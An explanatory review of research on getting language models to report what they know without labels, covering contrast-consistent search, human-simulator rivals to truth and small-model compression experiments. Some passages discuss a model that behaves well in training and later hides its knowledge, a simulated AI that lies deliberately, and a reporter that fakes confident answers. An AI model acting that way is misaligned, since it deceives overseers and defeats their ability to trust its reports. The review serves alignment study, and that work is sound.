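# Whether truth stays the most salient consistent feature as language models scale

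## Truth, coherent stances and salience: what the question means

Unsupervised elicitation means getting a language model to report what it knows about a task without using any correct labels. Interest in it comes from a weakness in the usual way of training models, which teaches them to imitate answers people write or to produce answers people rate highly. If people get something wrong, the model learns the error. If they cannot check an answer, the model may learn to produce text that only looks right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) attributed both failures to the training objective rather than to a lack of ability in the model, and doubted that scaling alone would remove them.

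On some tasks, people already judge less accurately than models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) paired blog posts by a man and a woman and asked five annotators to pick the man's. The annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a model with access to correct labels reached 80%. When the model was given the annotators' labels instead, it scored below 80%.

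One way around the problem is easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train on easy questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no known answers and usually relies on coherence instead. True answers are consistent with each other. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and neither can two different answers to the same sum. A method can therefore search for the most coherent set of answers, either in the model's internal state or in its predictions, and treat that set as what the model knows.

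A coherent stance is any assignment of true or false to many statements that passes a method's logical checks, whether or not the assignment is correct. Truth is one such stance, and popular opinion and the views of a fictional character may be others. The open question is whether these methods will still pick out truth as models scale, that is, as developers give them more parameters, training data and compute.

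### From activations to a loss

Most of the work starts from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet turned into an assistant. As the model processes a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. These numbers are called activations, and each list can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a feature of the text linearly represented when it corresponds to a direction in that space, so that texts with the feature lie further along that direction than texts without the feature.

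A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. A linear probe, the common kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the text is true. Finding good weights is routine with a few hundred correctly labeled statements. Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find them without labels.

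CCS begins with contrast pairs. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" is completed once with "Yes" and once with "No", so exactly one of the two texts is true. Their activations differ because the last word differs, and perhaps also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and did the same for "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the assumption in this step. The subtraction removes the most salient difference within a pair, and CCS then assumes that the next most salient difference is the model's knowledge, which may not be true.

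The subtraction also assumes that "yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. If it were wrong for all of them, the average "yes" activation would contain both the word and falsehood, and subtracting it should remove both. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unbalanced training sets of solutions to school math problems. As they expected, CCS did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than on a balanced set. It did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions, which they had not expected.

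After the subtraction comes the search for weights. Write p(yes) for the probe's output on the "yes" text and p(no) for its output on the "no" text. The loss on one pair, which the search tries to make small, is

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term, a squared difference, measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term measures confidence and is small only if at least one of the probabilities is near zero. CCS averages this loss over all the pairs without using any correct answers.

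Suppose that a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is their sum, 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25. One that gave 0 to both would have a confidence term of 0 but a consistency term of 1. Each term therefore penalizes a trivial solution that the other allows. To get an answer, Burns and colleagues averaged p(yes) and 1 − p(no), here 0.85, and took anything above 0.5 as "yes".

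If the two outputs are swapped, so that "yes" gets 0.2 and "no" gets 0.9, both terms and the total loss of 0.05 stay the same, but the answer is now that cats are not mammals. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale stands for truth. Burns and colleagues described a way to settle this without labels, but in their evaluation they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set. That rule makes a score below 50% impossible, so weak results look a little better than they are.

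On those terms CCS did well for its time. Burns and colleagues tested it with six models on ten datasets, ranging from movie reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for zero-shot prompting, in which one puts the question to the model and takes the likelier answer. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and this probe. CCS beat zero-shot prompting by nearly 13 points with T5 but did about two points worse with RoBERTa.

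Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to see whether CCS could recover knowledge that the model's output did not reflect. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy stayed at about 83%. They noted, though, that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than from imitating errors. All six models are small by present standards (T5 has 11 billion parameters), and the results matter now mainly as the first evidence that a search without labels could beat chance by a wide margin.

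### Three labelings that pass one check

CCS was based on the idea that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. This requirement does rule out some alternatives. Marks and Tegmark suggest that certain models may represent how closely two names are associated, such as "Beijing" and "China", before they represent truth. That feature would have much the same value for "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", so it would fail the consistency check.

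Opinions are harder to exclude. The table below labels four statements and their negations in three ways: by the facts, by a common misconception about the Great Wall, and by the stated views of Alice. Alice is a character from the prompts in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). She dislikes capitalism so much that she will not call anything a company.

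| Statement | Truth | Common misconception | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals. | true | true | true |
| Cats are not mammals. | false | false | false |
| 22 + 59 is 237. | false | false | false |
| 22 + 59 is not 237. | true | true | true |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. | false | true | false |
| The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon with the naked eye. | true | false | true |
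| Thai Beverage is a company. | true | true | false |
| Thai Beverage is not a company. | false | false | true |

In every column, each statement has the opposite label from its negation, so all three labelings pass. A probe that output exactly 1 for "true" and 0 for "false" would have a CCS loss of zero whichever column it followed, and the same holds for the thirteen other ways of labeling these four statements. Adding the rule that "A and B" is true only when both parts are true would not exclude any of the sixteen labelings, because the rule only determines the label of the compound statement. Logical rules exclude labelings when the statements constrain one another, as rival answers to one question do. Even then, they exclude only labelings that contradict themselves, so a misconception that people hold consistently would remain.

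Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that a probe can reach the best possible CCS loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions, even an irrelevant one such as whether the question has an even number of words. Suppose the probe outputs 1 on the "yes" text and 0 on the "no" text for questions with the feature, and the reverse for the other questions. The two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. They extended the result to probes with less extreme outputs, using a version of the confidence term that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. With that version, reversing a probe's answers on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

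The theorems establish that such probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, not that training finds them. A linear probe can only use what the activations encode along some direction, so it cannot find a feature the model does not represent, however low that feature's loss would be. Among the features it can find, the loss does not favor truth, and which one it finds depends on the wording of the prompt, the training procedure and the model itself. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues planted random words or a character's opinion in the prompts, label-free methods often tracked the planted feature instead of the right answer. A defender of CCS can accept all of this and still expect the method to work, but only if truth is the most salient of these features.

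### Measures of salience

Salience is how readily a method that uses no labels picks out one feature rather than another. Each study measures it in its own way, with no agreed scale.

Marks and Tegmark call a feature salient on a dataset when the activations vary a lot along its direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the directions along which activations vary most. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements separated along the top two of these directions. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and chose them to vary little in anything except truth. Few other features could be as salient on such data, so the result is little evidence about messier data.

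Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the differences within contrast pairs. The top component alone classified the answers with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS, and they took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature. They also found that CCS could sometimes do well with a single unlabeled pair. But PCA does not use consistency, so its similar accuracy could also mean that consistency contributes little to CCS. Farquhar and colleagues lean toward this reading. In their experiments, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would, which suggests that both find whatever is prominent in the activations.

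*Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that two principal components are enough to capture the variance related to truth, even with compound statements and German statements included. Averaging had already removed most other variation before this measurement, so the result shows how many dimensions the truth signal spans, but not how large it is compared with other features.

A more direct test is to give a label-free method data with two defensible labelings and see which one it recovers. Canavan and colleagues used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. They ran a range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, once with a prompt about accuracy and once with a prompt about leaning. Even with the accuracy prompt, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that matched leaning better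 than accuracy. Leaning therefore seems more salient than accuracy for that model on that dataset. However, a method can also score poorly on accuracy because the model does not know the facts. Comparing the method with a probe trained on correct labels can distinguish these explanations.

Wen and colleagues use the model's predictions rather than its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the labels with the highest mutual predictability, meaning how well the model can predict each label in a set from all the others. To measure this, they show the base model every labeled example except one, record the logarithm of the probability it gives the missing label, repeat this for each example and add up the results. Four labels that the model predicts with probability 0.9 each give a total of −0.42 (in natural logarithms), and four that it predicts with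 probability 0.6 give −2.04. Labels score higher when they follow a pattern the model can pick up from the examples. Giving every example the same label would also score highly, so they add a simple logical check, for instance that two different answers to one math problem cannot both be true.

They also built a task on which this method was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, they marked the one that mentioned the sun as better, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. Labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were no better than random guesses. A model of that size can presumably detect the word "sun", but nothing in the task connected the word with quality, so no label-free method could have been expected to find the rule.

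These measures can disagree, and all of them depend on the data and the prompt as well as the model. Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt but improved, with the model's weights unchanged, when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The effect was less regular on other models. Calling truth "the most salient feature" of a model is therefore a claim about that model on certain data with certain prompts.

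### Representing truth and having it stand out

The sun poems show that a model can represent a feature that no label-free method will find, and the same can happen with correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues ran T5 on DBpedia, where the task is to identify the topic of a short text. A linear probe trained on correct labels solved the task, so the activations encoded the answer linearly, but CCS and the other label-free methods scored around chance.

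Whether a model represents truth is a different question from whether truth stands out, and scale may affect the two differently. Burns and colleagues point out that a model represents truth only if it can judge whether a statement is true and actually does so while processing it. Larger models know more, which very likely helps. But they may also represent more of the other coherent stances, or represent them more sharply. Truth could then become harder to find without labels even as it becomes easier to find with them. Evidence that a supervised probe improves with model size therefore bears only on whether models represent truth.

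Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks does not show whether truth is the most salient feature either. People wrote the answer keys, and on questions that people can answer, a well-informed person's opinion is nearly always true. A probe with a high score might be tracking the truth, or it might be tracking a human simulator, a part of the model that answers with what a human would believe instead of what the model has worked out. The two give different answers where people are mistaken or ignorant, which are the cases unsupervised elicitation is meant for.

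The approach relies on the hypothesis that truth is so useful for predicting text that capable models will represent it prominently, with only a few other coherent stances beside it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that internet text comes from political groups, cultures, believers in various superstitions and famous people, so a good predictor has reason to represent what each of them believes, and they see no theoretical reason why truth should stand out.

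## Arguments about what scale should do

Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, made the optimistic case in December 2022. He considered a hypothetical successor to GPT-3 that would know things no person knows. He conceded that the published version of CCS probably would not find what such a model believes, but argued that a refined version could, because he expected larger models to represent truth in a simple way and to represent few things that resemble it.

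### Burns's case

Burns expected language models to learn and represent truth much as they do the tone of a movie review, because truth helps them predict text. A passage of true sentences usually continues with more true sentences, so a model that tracks whether the passage has been true so far can predict the rest better. Models seem to learn tone for the same reason, and often represent it in a simple form.

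On questions that people can answer, truth and informed opinion nearly always coincide, so training does little to make a model represent them separately. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 had a single truth-like feature, roughly "what a human would say is true", and that a superhuman model might add a second for what the model itself has worked out. If he was right, unsupervised elicitation needs a feature that appears only with scale. Burns acknowledged that his results did not show that a method would find it.

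It is not obvious why training on human text would produce the second feature, since no writer knows the answers in question. Burns imagined a prompt that lists very hard questions with correct answers, which the model could work out but no person could. He predicted that a good enough text predictor would continue the pattern and answer the next question correctly. To do so, the model must detect that the earlier answers are correct, which requires some internal representation of their truth.

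This argument covers only prompts that give the model a reason to expect superhuman answers. Given an ordinary question, the model may never compute the answer, which Burns thought was a serious worry. He compared such a model to MuZero, a program that plays board games better than any person but has no way of connecting its concepts to language. He proposed changing the conditions, for instance with a prompt suggesting that a truthful superhuman speaker might have written the text. He also thought it was easier to get a model to compute whether a statement is true than to get it to output the answer.

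The rest of Burns's plan depends on there being few truth-like features. He reasoned that a model often benefits from representing whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but rarely from representing whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could then list the candidates by finding one feature with a low CCS loss, searching for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If truth is on the list, they only have to identify which feature it is.

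Choosing among the candidates takes little information. One bit, the answer to a yes/no question, is enough to choose between two candidates. Three bits are enough for eight, and ten for 1,024. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would still be needed at this stage, and thought that even ten would not make much difference.

Ten well-chosen labeled questions could in principle supply the ten bits needed to reduce 1,024 candidates to one, since each label removes every candidate that gets the question wrong. But a question helps only if the candidates answer it differently. A human simulator that tracks the best-informed people gives the true answer to every question those people can answer, so no label they could supply would distinguish it from the truth. The last bit has to come from something other than labels. Burns proposed two tests to supply it, which are useful only once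 the list of candidates is short.

### Many writers, many stances

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that truth will stay the most salient consistent feature as models scale. They expect a good predictor of internet text to represent the beliefs of many groups and famous people. They also argue that better logical checks would not solve the problem. Stricter checks might exclude trivial features, such as which random word ends the prompt. But a person's beliefs are roughly consistent with each other, so a feature that tracks them would tend to pass any check that truth passes. Since they expect powerful models to be able to simulate other agents' beliefs, scaling would add more features that compete with truth, even as it added knowledge.

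*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes where such features might come from. In its account, many writers produce the training text. Each forms an intention to communicate something in line with their own beliefs and desires, and writes accordingly. A language model does not start with any one set of beliefs. As it processes a document, the context narrows down what the hypothetical author believes and wants.

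An example with invented numbers shows what this rewards. Suppose a model trains on long documents in which a writer labels a series of statements true or false. Informed writers, who are always right, produce 70% of the documents. Believers in a set of myths produce 20%, and a fictional character like Alice from the previous section produces 10%. Half of the statements are true. The believers and the character are each wrong about half of the statements, and their errors overlap only by chance.

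Prediction error here, in bits per verdict, is the average of −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the verdict the writer chose. A model that represents none of the three stances can only guess, so its error is 1 bit per verdict.

Suppose first that a model can identify which kind of writer it is predicting. If it represents only the truth, it predicts informed writers perfectly. The other writers agree with the truth half of the time, so the model's error is 1 bit on each of their verdicts and 0.3 bits on average. Representing the myths as well removes the error on the 20% of verdicts that come from believers, which lowers the average to 0.1 bits. Adding the character's views removes the remaining error.

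If a model cannot tell the writers apart and represents only the truth, the best it can do is give the correct verdict a probability of 85% (all of the informed writers plus half of the others), for an error of 0.61 bits. If it also represents the myths, it can raise that probability to 95% where the myths agree with the truth and lower it to 75% where they do not, which reduces the error to 0.55 bits.

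| Stances the model represents | Error if it cannot identify the writer | Error if it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truth | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Truth and the myths | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Truth, the myths and the character's views | 0.52 | 0.00 |

Every added stance lowers the error in both columns, and lowers it more when the writer is identified. The truth then reduces the error by 0.70 bits instead of 0.39, the myths by 0.20 instead of 0.06, and the character's views by 0.10 instead of 0.03, so the two mistaken stances gain the most in proportion. Real models fall somewhere between the two columns and move toward the right one over the course of a document. For example, if a writer denies one of the myths and the character is right about that statement, the chance that the writer is informed rises from 70% to 87.5%.

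If larger models are better at inferring who is writing, they benefit more from representing all three stances. This supports Farquhar and colleagues insofar as learning the facts doesn't remove a model's incentive to represent popular myths. It also supports Burns, because representing the truth is still more useful than representing the other two stances combined.

That ranking depends on the 70% figure. If the believers wrote 70% of the documents and the informed writers 20%, representing the myths would help prediction the most, and real text may look more like that on some topics. On questions that no writer can answer, representing the truth would not help prediction in this example. Training could still reward doing so through text that records how things turned out. Burns gave the example of a model that learns to predict news articles from their dates. Predicting next year's news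 requires knowledge of the world as well as of journalists' beliefs.

The example shows which features are useful for a model to represent. Features that save more bits may well become more salient, but the example does not establish this.

Much of the disagreement concerns what a model represents at one time. Farquhar and colleagues cite research showing that models can represent many features. This is compatible with Burns's hypothesis that a model represents only a few truth-like features consistently from one question to the next. On the account in *Language Models as Agent Models*, the number of stances a model represents depends on how far the context has narrowed down the author. A prompt that mentions Alice adds her views, and a bare question on a contested topic leaves many kinds of writer possible. Whoever runs the method can partly control this number by choosing the prompt. But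 choosing a prompt under which truth stands out requires a way to recognize that it does, and doing that without labels is the problem the method was meant to solve.

### Truth combined with other features

A second way for the list to grow is by combining features, which doesn't depend on what people believe. The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes/no features is a yes/no feature that holds when exactly one of the two holds. Truth can be combined this way with any property that a statement shares with its negation, such as being about geography. The resulting XOR is the same as truth, except that it is reversed on every statement about geography. A statement and its negation are either both reversed or both unchanged, so they still have opposite labels, and the XOR passes the negation check as well as truth does.

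Alice's stance has this form, since it reverses the truth on statements about whether something is a company. Popular opinion reverses the truth wherever most people are wrong. Every stance that passes the negation check is the XOR of truth with some property of the question. Most of these properties are useless, and the number of candidates depends on how many of the XORs a model represents.

The number of candidates can become very large. Suppose a model represents the truth and ten unrelated properties of questions. If it also represents the XOR of the truth with each single property, there are eleven candidates, and fewer than four bits are enough to pick one. If it represents the XOR of the truth with every combination of properties, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and picking one takes Burns's ten bits. With twenty properties, that number passes a million, and a real model represents far more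 than twenty. His plan could still work if each new property adds one candidate, but not if each one doubles the number.

Simple geometry suggests that a model that represents two features linearly does not automatically represent their XOR linearly. If the two features are the axes of a graph, the four combinations of yes and no are the corners of a square. A straight line can separate one corner from the other three, which is enough for "both" or "either". No straight line can separate two opposite corners from the other two, as XOR requires. A linear probe can therefore read an XOR only if the model uses an extra direction for it.

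*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post from January 2024, reports experiments on whether models do this. The post began as an attempt to refute the claim, but probes could read XORs that seemed to have no use. However, one reader tried something similar on a company's internal model, combining the name Alice or Bob with the tone of Amazon reviews, and got a weaker result. Probes found each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the XOR, though the reader had low confidence in this result. Even the 75% need not reflect an XOR, because a probe that detects whether at least one of the two features is present agrees with the XOR in three of the four combinations, and so scores 75% when all four are equally common.

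Commenters on the post offered two explanations. One is that some XORs are useful. For example, a model may need to reverse a value whenever a sentence contains "not". The other is that XORs arise by accident. If the same parts of the network carry two features, the presence of one slightly changes how the model represents the other, and a probe can detect the difference.

Either way, combinations of many features should be rarer and less salient than pairs. One participant was confident that basic features are more salient than derived ones, and thought the strongest version of the claim, that all XORs are equally salient, was clearly false. If so, XORs add to the features a probe could find, but few of them would be among the first that a label-free method finds.

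A feature can be an XOR and still be prominent, though. Truth on contrast pairs is an XOR, since whether the completed text is true depends on both the final word and the right answer. A model may represent such a combination prominently if it helps predict text, so "true according to Alice" is a more likely rival to truth than "true, but reversed for geography".

It is unclear whether scale makes useless XORs more common. One participant expected them to disappear as a model approached perfect prediction, since it would no longer need calculations that only might be useful. Another expected some accidental XORs even in small models. In a test on Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, probes scored above 75% only in the last layer, 16,000 steps into training. A test on one small model is weak evidence of how scale affects these XORs.

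Some readers of the CCS paper worried about odd truth-like features from the start. *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, also from December 2022, describes an email exchange in which Huben asked Burns about them. Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work rather than find something weirder, and Huben was satisfied. That was a fair reading of the results at the time, but it became harder to defend a year later, when Farquhar and colleagues showed that label-free methods often tracked features planted in the prompt.

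### Telling the candidates apart

If the list is short and truth is on it, Burns's first test uses questions that a superhuman model can answer but people can't. On these questions, "what a human would say" should come out near 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confidently true or false, so researchers could drop the candidate near 50/50.

The CCS loss contains a version of this test, since its confidence term penalizes a feature that gives 0.5 to both halves of a contrast pair. If the unlabeled training questions were too hard for people, the loss would favor the model's belief over an unsure human simulator, but it would favor neither on questions that people find easy.

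An early objection was that people are often confident and wrong. Someone who believes they have all the relevant information will answer confidently even if they have been deceived or have missed a subtle fact, and a simulation of that person would be equally confident. Burns replied that researchers choose the questions and can pick ones on which people have no opinion, and the objector agreed that this might work. This is a good reply because it is much easier to know that people have no opinion on a question than to know the answer. Researchers could identify the right feature on such questions and then use it on questions where people are confidently wrong, provided the model uses the same feature for both.

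The reply does not cover every kind of rival. A particular character may have an opinion on a question even when people in general do not. Representing confident astrologers, fictional oracles and experts who overstate their case would help a model predict text, and a simulated expert may be as confident as the model itself on questions that nobody can answer. The prompt Burns suggested, which hints at a superhuman speaker, might even make such a simulation more likely. Confidence also need not mean that a feature tracks knowledge, since a probe that gave firm answers to questions with no definite answer would pass the test too.

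The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another way a model could look confident. The center had asked for methods to make a trained model report what it knows. One idea was to reward a model for giving more varied answers, on the theory that a human simulator with limited information would say much the same thing each time. But a model could earn this reward by using its internal state as a source of randomness. It could pick one of the worlds a human would consider compatible with the evidence and answer as if that world were real. Its answers would be definite, and they would agree with each other because they all describe the same world.

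This counterexample shows that firm, coherent answers do not guarantee knowledge. It is a weaker objection to a method that searches a base model after training, because ordinary text prediction does not reward this particular behavior. The objection would be stronger if developers trained models to pass Burns's test instead of only using it to choose among features the model already had.

His second test concerns another feature that the search could confuse with the model's own belief, namely what the model predicts a misaligned AI would say. Suppose that the search has found both features but cannot tell which is which. They disagree exactly where the simulated AI says something false. Burns supposed that this AI would have to lie deliberately, which requires the model to represent, as part of the simulation, when the AI is lying. The disagreements should then be easier to predict from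 the model's representations of the simulated AI than from those of its own beliefs.

Burns presented this only as a sketch, and it has two gaps. He did not explain how to decide which parts of the model's activations belong to the liar and which to the honest belief, when the same network produces both. The test also depends on deliberate lying. A simulated believer in a myth is sincere and does not need to track where the myth departs from the facts, so the test cannot separate truth from the kind of rival that Farquhar and colleagues expect to be common.

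Neither test would help if a model tried to hide what it knows. The reader who had objected to the first test also suggested that a deceptive model might behave well in training and later produce only activations that match what a human would believe. Burns had assumed from the start that the model would not try to obscure its representations. Under that assumption, the first test is reasonably strong against a simulation of people in general but weak against a simulated character who is sure of the answer.

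### Whether truth is the simpler thing to report

One researcher who replied to Burns thought that how simply a model represents truth matters more than the number of rivals. If truth is linear in the activations, the critic argued, reporting it takes much less machinery than nearly any way of producing answers that merely look true. Supervised and unsupervised methods should then both work, but both may fail if truth is not linear. The critic framed the empirical question as whether "report the truth" is simpler than using the model's knowledge to give whatever answer minimizes the training loss.

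This framing comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a plan will do and what the camera will show. The developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it only on cases that people can judge with confidence, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases, such as when a thief has tampered with the camera.

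Two reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers match whenever people can judge correctly and differ when the camera is misleading. If the people labeling the training cases make mistakes, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

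When the labels are perfect, the choice between reporters depends on which is easier for training to produce, and scale affects this. The size of a human simulator depends on how complicated human reasoning is, which stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The size of a direct translator depends on the distance between the predictor's concepts and ours. A predictor that represents rooms and people needs little translation, but one that represents individual atoms needs a long procedure for working out how many people are in a room. If, to use invented numbers, the simulator took 1,000 units of description and the translator took one unit for every 100 concepts in the predictor, the simulator would become the simpler of the two once the predictor had more than 100,000 concepts.

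Christiano and colleagues recognized that this example is not very realistic and that it could not continue forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. They also noted that a translator can reuse the predictor's computation of what is going on, while a simulator has to redo the human reasoning for each question. A penalty on computation might therefore favor the translator, perhaps by more as models grow. They could not rule out that training on sufficiently difficult cases would make this advantage decisive, although they could construct cases where it would not.

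Christiano and colleagues also considered consistency, a year before CCS. A human simulator treats each case separately, so comparing its answers across many cases might expose it. For example, it would report tampering in one video but not in a nearly identical one where the evidence was hidden. But a dishonest reporter could pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. They suspected that some dishonest strategy could always do this, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They called this argument far from watertight and thought that some consistency check might still make honesty the easier option.

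The report sounds more pessimistic than its authors were because they were looking for a training strategy that would work in the worst case. They rejected any proposal that could conceivably fail, however unlikely the failure. Their counterexamples show that scale could favor the human simulator, but not how likely that is.

The human simulator is a more serious rival in language models than in the vault. In the vault, the reporter has to acquire a model of human reasoning that the predictor may not contain. A base model has probably already learned a good deal about what people would conclude, because it is trained to predict what they write, so a probe only has to find the human simulator there. On the other hand, learning from language should keep many of the model's concepts close to human ones and make translation easier. The critic was most doubtful about things that people do not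 understand at all, and had much less idea why a model would represent ordinary-language claims about them in a very simple way.

Even so, the critic gave better than even odds that truth would be the simpler thing to report, at least for some time past human level, and thought something rather strange would have to happen for every approach of this kind to fail. Burns gave his own hypothesis a probability of about 75–80%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. His hypothesis was that superhuman models would represent truth much as current models represent truth-like features, and most of his probability depended on also allowing developers to make this happen with a suitable prompt or a change in training. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance that truth will be the most salient feature in an unmodified model.

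They also disagreed about what the CCS results had shown. Burns found it surprising that a method without labels could compete with zero-shot prompting. The critic did not, because a model presumably has a clean internal representation of something very close to the answer it is about to give. A probe that found this representation would match prompting without getting any closer to what the model knows. On that view, a label-free method's results are informative only when they clearly beat the model's own answers, and CCS had beaten them only by a modest margin.

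## Small models trained from scratch on true and false text

These arguments are hard to test on a large model because nobody knows how many stances its training text contains or how common each one is. Some researchers have instead written the training text themselves and trained small models on it from scratch, so they know which answers are true, which are false, and whether the false ones follow a rule.

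Many of these experiments draw on the idea that learning to predict data is a form of compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) links this idea to the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of a dataset minimizes the length of the account plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. If true answers are shorter to describe than false ones, training might favor truth without labels.

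### Ten sums and two kinds of error

Suppose a training text contains ten sums, each appearing twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the wrong answers are random, while in the other they all come from a pupil who forgets to carry the one.

| Sum | Correct answer | Random error | Forgotten carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 38 | 65 | 68 | 55 |
| 46 + 27 | 73 | 71 | 63 |
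| 18 + 54 | 72 | 92 | 62 |
| 35 + 29 | 64 | 60 | 54 |
| 59 + 24 | 83 | 88 | 73 |
| 67 + 15 | 82 | 85 | 72 |
| 48 + 36 | 84 | 94 | 74 |
| 16 + 77 | 93 | 97 | 83 |
| 39 + 52 | 91 | 61 | 81 |
| 25 + 69 | 94 | 93 | 84 |

A single rule, addition, produces all the correct answers. The random errors follow no rule, so a description has to list them one by one. If each sum has 16 plausible wrong answers, recording which one occurred takes 4 bits, or 40 bits for ten sums and 4,000 for a thousand. Suppose that stating the rule for addition takes 30 bits. Stating the rule without the carry takes about as many, and it covers a thousand sums without any more bits.

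A model that learns addition can predict the correct answers to sums it has never seen. If the errors in its training text are random, memorizing them uses up capacity and does not help with new sums, so addition is the only pattern worth learning. If the errors instead follow a consistent wrong rule that is as short as addition and predicts as many answers, nothing in training favors the truth.

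The two texts would produce different results even in a model that only copied frequencies. After "27 + 38 =", such a model would give 65 a probability of 50% in both cases. With random errors, it would split the other 50% among 16 wrong answers, about 3% each, so the correct answer would be 16 times as likely as any one of them. With the forgotten carry, it would give the other 50% to 55, which would tie with 65.

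*Transcendence* (2024) describes this effect in models trained on the chess games of imperfect players. When a model nearly always plays the move it assigns the highest probability, it in effect takes a majority vote among the players, and can then play better than any of them. The vote removes errors that differ from player to player, but would keep an error that most of them share.

Vote splitting may be enough for unsupervised elicitation, since scattered errors do not form a coherent stance that a method could recover instead of the truth. But vote splitting does not show that training itself favors true answers.

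### Random errors against one false rule

Small networks can learn well despite random errors in their training data. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), networks trained on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers could memorize the errors and still solve every new problem correctly. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, they did not memorize the errors. This fits the compression account if the penalty discourages complexity. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that models learning addition still did well when up to 80% of the training answers were replaced at random. A model's own errors, which were biased in particular directions, did more harm than random errors at a similar rate.

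In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with a consistent false rule. The training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution. The wrong solutions either contained a random error or applied the same false rule throughout each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

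To remove the effect of vote splitting, Krestnikov divided the probability a model gave to the correct solution by the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error-writing program could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there were.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with one false rule. The false solutions in the second case were slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts get more probability. On problems where the two solutions were equally long, the share was 49.3%. The more common measure, how often a model rates the correct solution above one wrong solution, gave 87.4% with random errors. Most of that apparent preference for the truth came from vote splitting, in which the probability of an error is divided among many wrong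 solutions.

When one system was more common than the other, the models favored the more common one. A model with 3.5 million parameters assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when the false rule produced 60% of the training solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it produced 80%. Vote splitting cannot affect these figures, because the rule allows only one wrong solution to each problem. The results match the earlier example of informed writers and believers in myths, where the most useful stance to represent depended on who wrote most of the text.

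Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. When the replacements were consistent, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models with up to 86 million parameters rated the true paragraph above the false one in 46–49% of pairs, showing no preference for the truth. With random replacements, they rated the true paragraph higher in about 70% of pairs, but this isn't evidence of a preference for truth, because a model that copied frequencies would have done so in nearly every pair.

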